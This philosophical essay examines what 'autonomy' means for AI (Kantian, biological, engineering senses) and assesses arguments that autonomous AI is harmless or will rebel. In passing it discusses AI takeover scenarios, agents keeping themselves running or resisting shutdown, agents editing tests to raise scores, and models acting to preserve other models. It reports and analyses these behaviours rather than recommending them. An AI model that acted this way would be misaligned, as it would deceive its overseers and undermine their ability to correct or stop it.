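The principle permits some lies. When the Nazi police asked where Anne Frank's family was hiding, people working in the same building said they didn't know, to avoid giving the family away. If everyone with that purpose lied, the police might stop believing such answers, but they still wouldn't learn where anyone was. Lying for this purpose would still work if everyone did it, so the lie is permissible.

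The result depends on stating the real reason in full. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance whose designer lets it use its siren for non-emergency patients, under a separate rule for each route and time of day. Each rule would apply so rarely that other drivers would still make way even if every ambulance followed it. But the real reason behind all the rules is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren to save time, drivers would ignore sirens.

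A similar argument leads Hooker and Kim to a principle of respect for other agents' autonomy. If I interfere with your plans for a particular reason, I imply that anyone with the same reason may interfere with mine, so I endorse having my own decisions blocked. A robot may still pull you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, because your plan was to cross if no car was coming, but it must not take over your life. They conclude that truly autonomous machines would not oppress us.

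### Incoherent reasons and real harm

The argument moves from reasons that explain an action to reasons that justify it. A swindler tells a widow that her savings will be safe with him, because he wants her money and expects her to believe him. That explains the lie, and the police could use it to predict his next one. It doesn't justify lying, and he couldn't will that everyone do the same. Hooker and Kim would answer that a reason can explain an action only if the agent takes it to justify the action, and that a self-contradictory justification explains nothing. But people often act for reasons that conflict with their other commitments, and we can still understand why they acted. Unless "explain" has a special sense here, the third premise requires a much stronger kind of coherence than the modest kind the second needs.

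If the argument did succeed, it would also have the odd implication that a human swindler's lie is not an action at all, but something involuntary like a hiccup. Views that derive ethics from the nature of agency often face this difficulty. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, notes the worry that they may allow only perfect agents to exist, which would leave nobody to criticise for falling short. Kant's scoundrel is a more familiar figure, who is free and bound by the moral law but breaks it. If a machine could be autonomous in this way, its autonomy would not guarantee good behaviour.

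Even if the argument succeeds, machines that fail the test could still harm us. Hooker and Kim mention a caregiver robot that might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. By their standard the robot may not be acting at all, but it would still kill the cat. Mosquitoes don't act in that sense either, and they kill hundreds of thousands of people a year by spreading malaria.

Hooker and Kim accept part of this. They say that a merely independent machine can ignore any code of ethics its makers program into it, and that laws should therefore require any independent machine to be truly autonomous. Building such a machine would be extremely difficult, because it would have to produce its own reasons, work out what would happen if everyone acted on them, and reject those that failed. They treat a neural network's output as a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. Today's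 coding agents can write out a reason for every step, but that would satisfy Hooker and Kim only if those reasons actually explained what the agents did.

Hanna argues in *On the Impossibility of Kantbots* that no computer could be autonomous in Kant's sense, because only living animals can have free will and practical agency. If he is right, the safeguard that Hooker and Kim recommend is unavailable, and every independent machine will be the kind they consider dangerous.

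### The shmagency objection

Constitutivism is the attempt to derive what we ought to do from what it is to be an agent. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) associates it mainly with Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, and notes that some would add Kant. Hooker and Kim's argument has the same form, so it faces an objection that Enoch made famous.

On Hanna's view, machines would not be agents at all, and Enoch questions why a non-agent should care about that. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains the objection with an example from chess. Someone who isn't trying to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing chess. But if the building is about to collapse, she has no reason to move her rook just because it is the correct chess move. The aims of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency, and he imagines a "shmagent",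 a being very like an agent but without whatever aim is essential to agency. When a philosopher tells the shmagent that it can't count as an agent unless it meets certain standards, it replies that it is happy as it is. A machine that lies for convenience could give Hooker and Kim the same reply, and its lies would still deceive people even if they didn't qualify as actions.

Ferrero defends constitutivism by contrasting agency with chess. A chess player can step outside the game to consider whether to go on playing, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. So the shmagent can't issue its challenge without doing what it claims to reject. If it merely utters the words without weighing reasons, it doesn't challenge the theory.

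Silverstein objects that agency is easy to escape, since people do it every time they fall asleep. He thinks a better reply is that only beings capable of acting on reasons can have reasons. In his view, squirrels don't act for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reason a squirrel has to become an agent, and the same goes for a shmagent.

These replies may well save constitutivism as a theory of where reasons come from, but they do much less to make machines safe. Ferrero accepts that beings wholly indifferent to the standards of agency can exist, and says only that they can't raise a philosophical challenge. A machine can be dangerous without raising one. Silverstein's reply has the same limitation, because we can't give a machine a reason to stop if it has no reasons.

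Ferrero also saw no grounds for expecting such beings to behave much like agents for long, except in extraordinary circumstances. Modern training provides such grounds, since it rewards models for completing human tasks. A model may therefore behave like an agent across a wide range of work even if moral standards do not bind it. Alternatively, a model that can weigh reasons may already be an agent in Ferrero's sense. The standards of agency would then bind it, but he allows that even real agents can be massively defective.

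### Autonomy as a restraint

The rebellion argument infers from AI systems' autonomy that they will set their own goals and turn on us. Kant says that a rational being sets itself ends, but he adds in the same passage that it must never treat any rational being merely as a means. A machine with Kantian autonomy would therefore be subject to its own law against killing or enslaving people for its purposes. It might break that law, as Kant's scoundrel does, but it would have a reason not to. A machine that recognised no moral law would lack Kantian autonomy, so people who fear an amoral machine fear something other than autonomy in Kant's sense.

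People who argue that autonomy makes AI dangerous may mean personal autonomy, since a person can reflect on a ruthless goal and endorse it. They then need evidence that AI systems can examine and endorse their own goals, and a coding agent's ability to work all night without help isn't evidence of that. Or they may mean a capable machine that pursues a harmful objective and never questions it. Such a machine is heteronomous in Kant's sense. Its lack of Kantian autonomy doesn't make it safe, because it also lacks the restraint that Kant thought autonomy provides.

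## Autonomy in biology, and the claim that what is not alive wants nothing

A bacterium fails Kant's test for autonomy, because it can't consider whether to swim towards sugar. Many theoretical biologists would still call it autonomous, and wouldn't call any computer autonomous, because a bacterium makes and repairs itself and a computer doesn't. Some people who think AI is harmless rely on this difference. They say that a machine isn't alive, so it wants nothing and won't try to take over the world.

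In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things have autopoiesis in common, from the Greek for "self" and "making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which keep the network going and separate the system from its surroundings. Defining life by a list of features such as growth and reproduction would exclude most mules, which are alive but can't reproduce.

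A cell is the simplest example. It takes in nutrients, and its chemical reactions turn them into proteins and fats. Some of the proteins speed up the reactions. The fats form a membrane, which holds the ingredients close enough together for the reactions to continue. If the reactions stopped, the membrane would fall apart.

A car factory also consists of many connected processes, but it makes cars, not itself. People from outside built it, and they repair its roof and replace its worn-out robots. Maturana and Varela called machines that produce something other than themselves allopoietic. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, quote a 1974 paper in which Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe call such systems "by constitution non-autonomous", since what they do has no bearing on how they came to exist or what holds them together. A welding robot's bad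 welds, for example, cost its owner money but don't damage the robot.

### Closed organisation, adaptivity and precariousness

Varela later wanted a definition that also covered systems that don't physically make their own parts. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), he called a system autonomous if its processes form a closed loop, each helping to bring about the others, and if the loop makes the system a recognisable unit. His examples included the nervous system and the immune system. "Closed" describes only the organisation; a cell, for example, still needs food from outside. Varela also held that a system either is autopoietic or isn't, whereas engineers can make a machine gradually more independent.

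Varela (1997) later connected this organisation to behaviour. He argued that by making itself a distinct thing, an organism gains a point of reference for its dealings with everything else. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to a cell that needs it.

Autopoiesis explains the difference between a cell that holds together and one that has fallen apart, but not why some situations are better than others for a cell that is still intact. To fill this gap, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). Adaptivity is a system's capacity to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to act before it reaches them. For example, a bacterium in a thinning patch of sugar changes direction well before it starves.

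Di Paolo also emphasises precariousness, meaning that the system's parts would decay if its activity stopped. Unlike a stone, a cell has to stay active to keep existing. He thinks caring begins with precariousness, because a system whose existence isn't guaranteed has a stake in getting things right.

A living thing can still steer towards things that don't keep it alive. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals they can't use as food. Such a chemical is a goal in the functional sense, but it does the bacterium no good.

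### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo reviewed how researchers in artificial life, who build programs, robots and chemical systems that imitate living things, use the word "autonomy". They found no common definition and proposed distinguishing behavioural from constitutive autonomy. Behavioural autonomy concerns how a system acts, particularly whether it copes with its environment stably and flexibly. A system can have it even if a designer decided what the system is for and what counts as part of it. Constitutive autonomy concerns how a system exists, and requires that the system's own processes make it a distinct thing. Operational independence, which is what engineers mean by autonomy, is a form of behavioural autonomy.

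Froese and his co-authors find fault with both approaches. Definitions based on behaviour are so easy to meet that one author they quote credits a thermostat with an "overriding concern". Definitions based on constitution are more precise, but they exclude nearly everything that isn't an organism, including most of what artificial life researchers build. Froese and his co-authors therefore treat the two as separate dimensions, so that a system can have a great deal of one and none of the other. In their view, artificial agents had become more autonomous in behaviour over the previous decade or so, but most researchers hadn't tried to make them more autonomous in constitution.

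The test cases differ on these two dimensions. A thermostat has a little behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy, since it stays intact even if it lets the pipes freeze. A chess program is the same whether it wins or loses. An AI coding agent can work for hours and get around obstacles, but deleting the wrong database doesn't change the values in its network. Its developers may retrain it on such mistakes, but then they, not the agent, are maintaining it. A bacterium has few behaviours but full constitutive autonomy.

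A conscientious adult is autonomous in both the biological sense, because her body maintains itself, and the moral sense, because she decides for herself how to act. She can decide to put her body at risk by giving a kidney to a stranger or going on hunger strike. Her biology explains why she gets hungry, but it doesn't follow that everything she pursues serves her survival.

Di Paolo has imagined a machine that would be harder to classify, which he described to the science writer Amanda Gefter for the April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* The robot has to keep using its skills or they weaken, but using them can make it overheat, so it has to manage its temperature and energy while maintaining the skills it needs to manage them. It isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't make its own motors or batteries. But its skills, energy and temperature depend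 on one another, and bad choices would break the loop, so it may satisfy Varela's wider definition. Di Paolo expects that such a robot, if given a job, might ask whether the job could wait until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars and suggest that they go instead.

Theorists disagree about whether a computer program could ever have constitutive autonomy. Researchers have simulated autopoietic systems since 1974, but several theorists, including Varela in his later work, deny that a simulated system could actually be autopoietic. People who dismiss the danger of AI don't need to settle this. They can point out that today's AI systems clearly lack constitutive autonomy, but that leaves open what its absence implies about the danger of AI.

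### Searle on consciousness and motivation

The philosopher John Searle based his dismissal on consciousness, which he regarded as a biological product of brains. In October 2014 he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computers are not conscious.
2. Without consciousness, a computer has no real motivation.
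3. A superintelligent computer could set out to destroy us by itself only if it had a real motivation to do so.
4. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us.

Searle supported his claim about consciousness with a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book for matching symbols. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything either, because it too only manipulates symbols by rule.

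He did not think it mattered whether a computer that can fly a plane or win at chess is conscious. He also accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. But he wrote that if we worry about a malicious superintelligence, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real".

"Motivation" changes its meaning here, as "autonomy" does in the obedience argument. If it means felt desire, something without consciousness plausibly has none, but Searle has given no reason to think that only a machine with felt desires could destroy us. If it means whatever makes a system steer towards an outcome, a machine would need a motivation to pursue our destruction, but a lack of consciousness doesn't rule one out. Hibbard (2014) makes this point with Searle's own examples in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*: computers that fly planes and drive cars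 are dangerous because of what they do, which is why Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, accepts Searle's Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion and shows that it still doesn't rule out a robot uprising. Searle had admitted that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour a human brain produces. Suppose someone makes such a duplicate of a football fan. The fan may form a new desire, such as for Manchester United to win the league, and act on it. The duplicate will form some internal state that makes it act in the same way. Häggström calls this state a z-desire, after the philosophers' zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. People can also come to want to wipe out humanity, so a duplicate could form a z-desire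 to do so, which would be as dangerous as a real desire.

His other example, a chess program, already exists. It scores positions with a formula and tunes the numbers in that formula by playing many fast games against versions of itself. If the tuning favours certain positions with both rooks on the c-file, the program starts moving its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It has acquired a new z-desire that serves its z-desire to win, and it plays exactly as it would if both desires were real.

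A chess program also defends its king. It will give up its queen to prevent checkmate, without feeling alarm or having any idea what a king is. Searle said that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, hadn't literally played chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing, but lacking consciousness didn't prevent it from winning.

Defenders of Searle can compare computers with simpler tools. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, the political theorist Peter Levine writes that our best computers are no more likely to rise up against us than our best tables and chairs, because none of them want anything. But a table doesn't want anything in either sense. It does nothing to return to the window if someone moves it away, whereas a chess program looks for another attack if someone blocks its first.

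Searle might also say that a machine has goals only relative to an observer. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he distinguished the information in a conscious mind, which exists whatever anyone thinks about it, from the information in books, computers and temperature gauges, which exists only relative to the people who use it. On this view, nothing in Deep Blue is really an attempt to win. That may be right about meaning, since a piece of wood is a bishop only because people treat it as one. But a self-driving car can steer round a fallen tree, or into a crowd, whether or not anyone interprets it as pursuing a goal.

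### Bostrom's neutrality about consciousness

Rob Bensinger replied to Searle, and to a similar argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe. Bensinger thinks both critics had in mind a film plot in which AI becomes more and more human until it feels resentment and rebels. In the scenario that worries Bostrom, AI only becomes better at predicting the world and choosing plans, and comes to treat people as resources or competitors in those plans.

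Bostrom does not assume that such a system would be conscious. He calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience). In a footnote, he also declines to assume that a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. Unlike Searle, he believes it could, but he considers the question irrelevant to his concerns. Bensinger notes that Searle mentions neither passage in his review.

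Bensinger imagines someone trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush her. She would want to know which positions Deep Blue steers towards and how good it is at reaching them, and wouldn't care whether it really counted as a chess player. He also cites Knight Capital, a financial firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty code led its trading programs to make millions of unintended trades. The programs had no malice, but they also didn't resist attempts to stop them, so the case supports only the claim that software can do great harm without wanting to. Deep Blue is better evidence for Bostrom's concern, because it counters an opponent's efforts to thwart it.

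Bensinger concedes that human-level planning might turn out to require something like human consciousness, so none of this proves that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. If planning does require consciousness, a machine without it would be safe because it planned badly. Searle's argument would then reassure us only until someone built a conscious machine that planned well.

### Boden on needs

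The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who spent decades studying AI, gave a different reason for calm. Boden, in *Robot says* (2018), argues that computers can't have needs, cravings or desires, so nothing matters to them. The New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), recalls that people often asked her whether robots would, or could, take over society. She answered that "they certainly won't want to", because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". Her argument can be set out in five steps:

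1. Things matter to a being only if it has needs.
2. Living things have needs, such as food, warmth and sleep, but computers have none.
3. So nothing matters to a computer.
4. So computers won't want to take over.
5. So they won't take over.

The first four steps could all be true if "want" means felt concern. The last step requires "want" in the functional sense, because a machine's actions depend on what it steers towards. Boden begins her essay by comparing an AI system to John Marcher, the hero of a Henry James novella. Marcher is helpful and considerate to his friend May for years, although neither she nor anyone else has ever really mattered to him. But if he can behave considerately without caring, we can't predict a machine's behaviour from its lack of care.

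Boden had drawn the necessary distinction herself in a 2016 interview, Oxford University Press' *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*. She said that emotions have a felt side, which nobody understands, and a functional side, which helps a creature with several goals decide what to do next. AI can in principle model the functional side. Her example was MINDER, a program that simulates a nursemaid who must feed several babies and keep them out of ditches. She has only two hands, so the program works out which tasks are urgent and which can wait. In her 2018 essay, as the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions* reports, Boden wrote that this wasn't real anxiety, because "the computer couldn't care less". That seems right, but MINDER still ranks tasks by urgency, putting a baby near a ditch ahead of one that is only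 hungry.

The neuropsychiatrist David Silbersweig, whom the institute quotes, replied that a complex artificial system might one day have some form of subjective experience. He may be right, but his reply leaves the impression that machines are safe until they can feel. The blog post *meh bots* (2018) gives a more useful answer here. It accepts that no current computer has anything quite like human motives, but describes a self-driving car whose goal is to avoid collisions. The car might decide that the best method is to force everyone else off the road, and it wouldn't need to care about collisions or the other drivers to do so.

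Boden's argument rules out some motives for harm. A machine that feels nothing won't seek revenge or envy its owner's status, and many fictional robots rebel for these reasons. But feeling also restrains people, as when concern for pedestrians makes a driver more careful.

### Self-preservation as a core goal

In her Quanta essay, Gefter uses Di Paolo's ideas to answer the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had told her that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive in order to achieve the goals people give it. (Gefter also disputes how Hinton and others describe certain model tests, which is a separate matter.) Her argument against him runs as follows:

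1. A system cares about its own survival only if its existence is precarious and depends on what it does.
2. Today's language models and agents are not like that, since what they say has no effect on what they are.
3. A system that did care about its survival would put existing first and its assigned tasks second.
4. So self-preservation can't be a subgoal and has to be the core goal.
5. So we needn't fear that AI will develop a will to live and trick or destroy us to avoid shutdown, unless we tell it to.

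This is the most carefully grounded of the three dismissals, because the enactive approach, the tradition of Varela and Di Paolo, explains why living things care about anything. A cell doesn't keep itself going in order to achieve something else. If "self-preservation" means an organism's concern for its own existence, Gefter has good reason to say that it can't begin as a subgoal of somebody else's task.

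But Hinton's claim was that a system might act to keep itself running because it can't finish its work otherwise. This requires a goal in the functional sense and some ability to predict how shutdown would affect the work. The chess program defends its king for the same kind of reason, since checkmate would lose it the game. Caring about the king for its own sake would not make the program protect it any more.

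A defender of the enactive approach could object that the king isn't the program, and that the program does nothing to save itself when someone switches it off. That is true, because nothing in its model of the world represents the computer it runs on. A coding agent does deal with the computer it runs on. If the process that runs its work keeps crashing halfway through a job, the agent may change the settings so that the process restarts automatically. Once the job is done, it can let the process end, whereas an organism that cared about existing would still try to stay alive.

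People sometimes treat their own survival as a means, too. A dying woman may accept painful treatment only so that she can finish a book, even if survival was once her core goal. She is a living thing with needs, so even a system with full constitutive autonomy can have an instrumental reason to stay alive.

Whether most goals give a capable machine such a reason, and how strong it would be, are questions about planning that Gefter's premises about metabolism and precariousness don't answer. Gefter grants in her essay that AI could act as if it wanted to survive if people told it to, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in the same essay that systems with access to our bank accounts could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

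### Borrowed goals and open-ended competence

A defender of these dismissals can avoid equivocating by claiming that the two kinds of goal are connected in practice. On this view, a machine with no stake in its own existence has only the goals people give it, and those goals work in the situations people prepared it for. In an unfamiliar situation, the machine has to tell what matters from what doesn't, and only a being to which things matter can do that reliably. Taking power from humanity would involve one unfamiliar situation after another, so a machine that is neither alive nor close to it would fail.

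*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) takes the related position that sophisticated agency requires "mortal" computation, which is inseparable from the particular hardware it runs on and ends when that hardware does. An ordinary AI model would not qualify, because its owners can copy it to other machines.

This claim is about what machines can do, so evidence of their performance can count against it. If it is right, systems without needs or bodies should become unreliable on long tasks with unforeseen obstacles. METR's and OpenAI's measurements suggest otherwise. Between 2025 and late 2026, agents became able to complete far longer tasks and finished more of them without human help. While working, agents diagnose unexpected faults and change their plans. The models did not become more alive over that period, since they still had no metabolism and a failed task still left them intact.

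The same evidence also gives the defender some support, because agents still do much worse where the work calls for judgment, as when METR asked them to design evaluations. A being with no stake in the result might lack the judgment to decide what is worth measuring. There may be a limit beyond the tasks that agents can now complete, but better training overcame the limits that people could have pointed to in 2025. Anyone who thinks the obstacle is the absence of life should explain why so much open-ended work turned out not to require life. A bacterium, conversely, has everything at stake and very little competence, so whatever produces a stake in existing doesn't by itself produce competence.

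Brittle goals aren't reassuring either. In an unfamiliar situation, a system may fail because it can't do anything useful, which is harmless and mostly wastes money. Or it may stay competent and do harm by pursuing a goal that differs from what people meant, like the car that forces others off the road. The claim about borrowed goals gives a reason to expect both kinds of failure.

*On the possibility of deep alignment* argues that instilling values in an AI system makes sense only if the system can value things. If so, a machine to which nothing matters can't acquire good or bad values, though it may still act. The paper accepts that a genuinely motivated AI might be self-interested, but regards that as a problem people could at least address, as parents and teachers do with children.

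### Hossaini on life-like machines

Ali Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Boden and Di Paolo that today's machines pursue only the goals people assign them, and that real agency has so far appeared only in living things. Because intelligence doesn't motivate anything by itself, he thinks a sudden leap in machine intelligence is a less plausible threat than machines that acquire the agency of simple organisms. An organism's first priority is survival, and he traces both hostility and docility to it.

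Evolution produced this kind of agency long before it produced intelligence. Hossaini mentions slime mould, which has no brain but solved a famously hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. He also describes a crude robot from the 1990s that learned to avoid obstacles and recognise objects using a very simple neural network and the limits of its own body and senses. He says that bacteria kill more people than smart bombs do, and argues that if such a robot could gather energy and build its own replacements, it could spread like an invasive species and do widespread harm without being clever.

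He therefore wants engineering standards that stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment. He also wants people to monitor the internet for unexplained flows of energy and information, and to have methods from epidemiology ready to contain anything they find. An advantage of these proposals is that engineers can measure energy use far more easily than motives. The proposals would also apply to Di Paolo's imagined robot if anyone built one that could get its own energy from its environment.

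Hossaini makes a good case that life-like machines could be dangerous without intelligence. His case that they are the more likely threat is weaker, because it assumes that a machine must have an organism's self-interest before it can threaten us. His own example of smallpox counts against that assumption. He lists it among the invaders that cause harm without intelligence, but he also explains that viruses are inert outside a host's cells and don't count as alive. Smallpox therefore killed hundreds of millions of people without meeting his definition of an agent. An energy audit would also miss a coding agent with a harmful goal, because the agent would run on electricity its owner pays for.

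## The claim that autonomous AI will choose its own goals and rebel

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told political and business leaders at Davos that AI is an agent and not just another tool. In the World Economic Forum's recording of the talk, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compares AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He says that anything that wants to survive learns to lie, and that the past four years have shown that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive". In the discussion after the talk, he brings up the traditional story of a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his northern enemies. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and weak, and took it for themselves. Harari says people understand that mercenaries have "a mind of their own, maybe they will rebel",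 but don't see that the same could be true of AI.

The talk and the discussion together contain nearly the whole rebellion argument. Harari starts with a machine that makes decisions without direction, which is operational independence, and concludes that it will have a will and revolt. He can't mean a felt wish to survive, because he says in the same talk that there is no evidence that AIs feel anything. The comparison with mercenaries doesn't support his conclusion either, because they already wanted land and wealth when the king hired them, so they had a reason to turn on him as soon as they could. An AI would need some goal that conflicted with its employer's, and the ability to make decisions by itself doesn't give it one.

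Journalists often say that AI has "gone rogue". In April, Fortune (2026) asked "Why does AI go rogue?" in an article about University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating patterns in human data, or that the cause might be "something resembling AI solidarity". Four months later, in the same magazine, Ahmed (2026) argued in *‘Going rogue’* that such language suits technology companies, because people who think AI agents act autonomously will hold the makers less responsible. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of a case involving Anthropic that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

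Ahmed also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that agents in its tests had directed sustained and potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations "without specific prompting". People may well have set the agents a task, and the agents may have found harmful ways of doing it without being told to. In that case the agents were still carrying out their task, whereas "rogue" suggests that they had thrown off their instructions.

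### Goals "generated from within"

Some AI researchers also define autonomy as choosing one's own goals. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) divides things into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal. For example, a cup is someone's agent while it holds their coffee. An autonomous agent has goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents".

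Luck and d'Inverno had a technical reason for this definition. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never begin, so some agents must produce goals themselves. They say that these agents have motivations, meaning desires or preferences that give rise to goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank. In their formal notation, an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

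Luck and d'Inverno's example is much more modest than their definition suggests. A factory robot has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation, which mean fitting tyres to cars, keeping its battery charged and avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, it stops fitting tyres and adopts the goal of recharging. Nobody told it to recharge at that moment, so Luck and d'Inverno count the goal as the robot's own. But somebody chose the robot's motivations, so under this definition an engineer can make a robot autonomous by adding a motivation to its program.

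In a later chapter, *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe connect the definition to the dictionary's "freedom of will" and to the Greek words for self and law. They say an autonomous agent makes its own rules for living, "or in our terms, goals". Replacing rules with goals changes the meaning considerably, because a law in Kant's sense determines which goals a person may pursue, and a robot's goal of recharging its battery does not. The three writers note that many of their colleagues use "autonomy" to mean independence, and they accept independence as a practical approximation to the ability to generate goals. Anyone who accepts this approximation might measure how long a machine works without help and report the result as a measure of whether it sets its own goals.

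### Four meanings of "chooses its own goals"

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. Someone might say the agent chose its own goal in any of four situations.

An agent may choose its own goals in the sense that it derives subgoals, such as installing a library it needs. Operational independence supports this reading, because an agent that works unattended has to decide the intermediate steps itself. Subgoals can be dangerous, since a harmless task can have a harmful shortcut, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks staying in operation is a subgoal of almost any task.

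The agent may also reinterpret its goal as it learns more about the world. For example, it may discover what the program is for and take "pass the tests" to mean "work properly for the customers". This requires autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, the ability to learn from experience. The change may be an improvement, as in this example, or it may leave the agent with a goal very different from anything the company wanted.

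Training may also have given the agent a goal nobody intended, such as getting a high test score by any means, including editing the tests. We can explain this without using "autonomy" in any sense. An agent can have such a goal while a person watches its every step, and it didn't choose the goal, just as people don't choose to be afraid of spiders. Specialists worry about this case in particular because the developers may not know about the goal until the agent acts on it.

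Finally, the agent may ask whether passing tests is worth doing, decide that it isn't, and devote itself to protecting rivers. This is what most people imagine when they hear that a machine will choose its own goals, and it requires Kantian or personal autonomy. How dangerous it would be depends on the new goal. An agent that followed Kant's moral law would refuse to treat people merely as means, but an agent with only personal autonomy could endorse a ruthless goal.

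Biological autonomy doesn't clearly support any of these readings. A bacterium has a goal that nobody assigned to it, but it didn't choose that goal. The goal comes from the bacterium's self-maintaining organisation, which today's AI systems lack.

AI agents already work for hours without help, which is good evidence that they derive subgoals, such as installing a library. People who predict rebellion mistakenly treat this as evidence that agents will also adopt new final goals, such as protecting rivers.

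Even an agent that had chosen its goals in the fullest sense might not rebel. It would have a reason to rebel only if one of its goals conflicted with what people wanted, it expected to gain more by resisting them than by obeying, bargaining or asking permission, and nothing else it cared about outweighed that gain. An agent that wrongly reinterprets its task may accept correction when somebody explains the mistake. One that often cheats by editing tests may still stop when its user tells it to. An agent devoted to protecting rivers might pursue that goal by applying for a job with an environmental charity.

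In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds a similar gap in arguments that AI would resist shutdown. Staying in operation might help an agent with one of its goals but conflict with another, such as respecting people's preferences. Predicting resistance therefore requires knowing all of the agent's goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that an existential catastrophe would itself get in the way of many goals. An agent that wants to sell as many shoes as possible, for instance, needs customers. He concludes that people who predict disaster need to defend these further assumptions, not that AI is safe. The specialists at least try to defend them, by appealing to flaws in training and to the usefulness of resources. The word "rebel" makes the assumptions easy to overlook, because human rebels already have grievances.

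### The finality argument

Several of the best-known writers on AI risk, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, think that a rational AI would never adopt a new final goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls their reasoning the finality argument. It goes like this:

1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. Changing its final goal would be one of those actions.
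3. If it changed the goal, it would stop working towards the current one and would achieve less of it.
4. So a rational agent will not change its final goal.

Suppose an AI has a utility function *U* that counts paperclips, and it considers replacing it with a function *V* that counts stamps. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps *U*, but only ten if it switches, because it would then spend its time on stamps. The agent hasn't switched yet when it makes the decision, so it compares the options by *U*:

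E[*U* | keep *U*] = 1,000,000, and E[*U* | switch to *V*] = 10.

It keeps *U*. The stamps it could have made don't count at all, even if there would have been a billion of them.

Bostrom's best-known thought experiment depends on this reasoning. People give an AI the final goal of making paperclips, and it improves itself until it is far more capable than they are. Its goal stays the same, so it eventually turns the whole universe into paperclips. This would be a catastrophe, but the AI would not have chosen its own goal or rebelled against the one it had. Totschnig points out that some people find hope in the same argument, because if people could give an AI the goal of serving humanity, it would do so faithfully forever.

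Totschnig first considers two objections to the finality argument, both of which he finds inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when a political campaigner gives up her cause to devote herself to her family, so a machine might too. Defenders reply that evolution left people with competing drives and no truly final goal, and that engineers can build a machine without such conflicts. The second is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence, and that only a mad person would turn everything into paperclips. Bostrom replies that an artificial mind need not share our sense of what is absurd.

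### Totschnig on what a goal means and whether it is valid

The objection Totschnig considers decisive is that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world, partly because the agent has to interpret the goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen had asked what Bostrom's AI would count as a paperclip. Once it has used up all the paper and all the people who could use paperclips, the bent wires it makes can't hold anything together. If they are no longer paperclips, converting the universe into them doesn't achieve the goal. Totschnig thinks the answer depends on difficult questions about what determines a word's meaning, so we can't predict what a superintelligent AI would conclude.

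A designer might try to avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that even technical terms depend on other terms, and ultimately on scientific theories. For example, the definition of a metre refers to the distance light travels in a fraction of a second, so it assumes a certain understanding of light and time. If that understanding proved mistaken, the AI would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless. Someone today would have the same trouble with an order that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released by burning. She could take the order as its writer understood it and find it impossible to carry out, or try to work out what the writer would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

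Totschnig therefore accuses defenders of the finality argument of equivocating too. They say a rational agent must have a "well-defined" goal, which is plausible if it means a goal clear enough to act on. But they then treat the goal as perfectly definite and rigid, which he thinks no goal can be.

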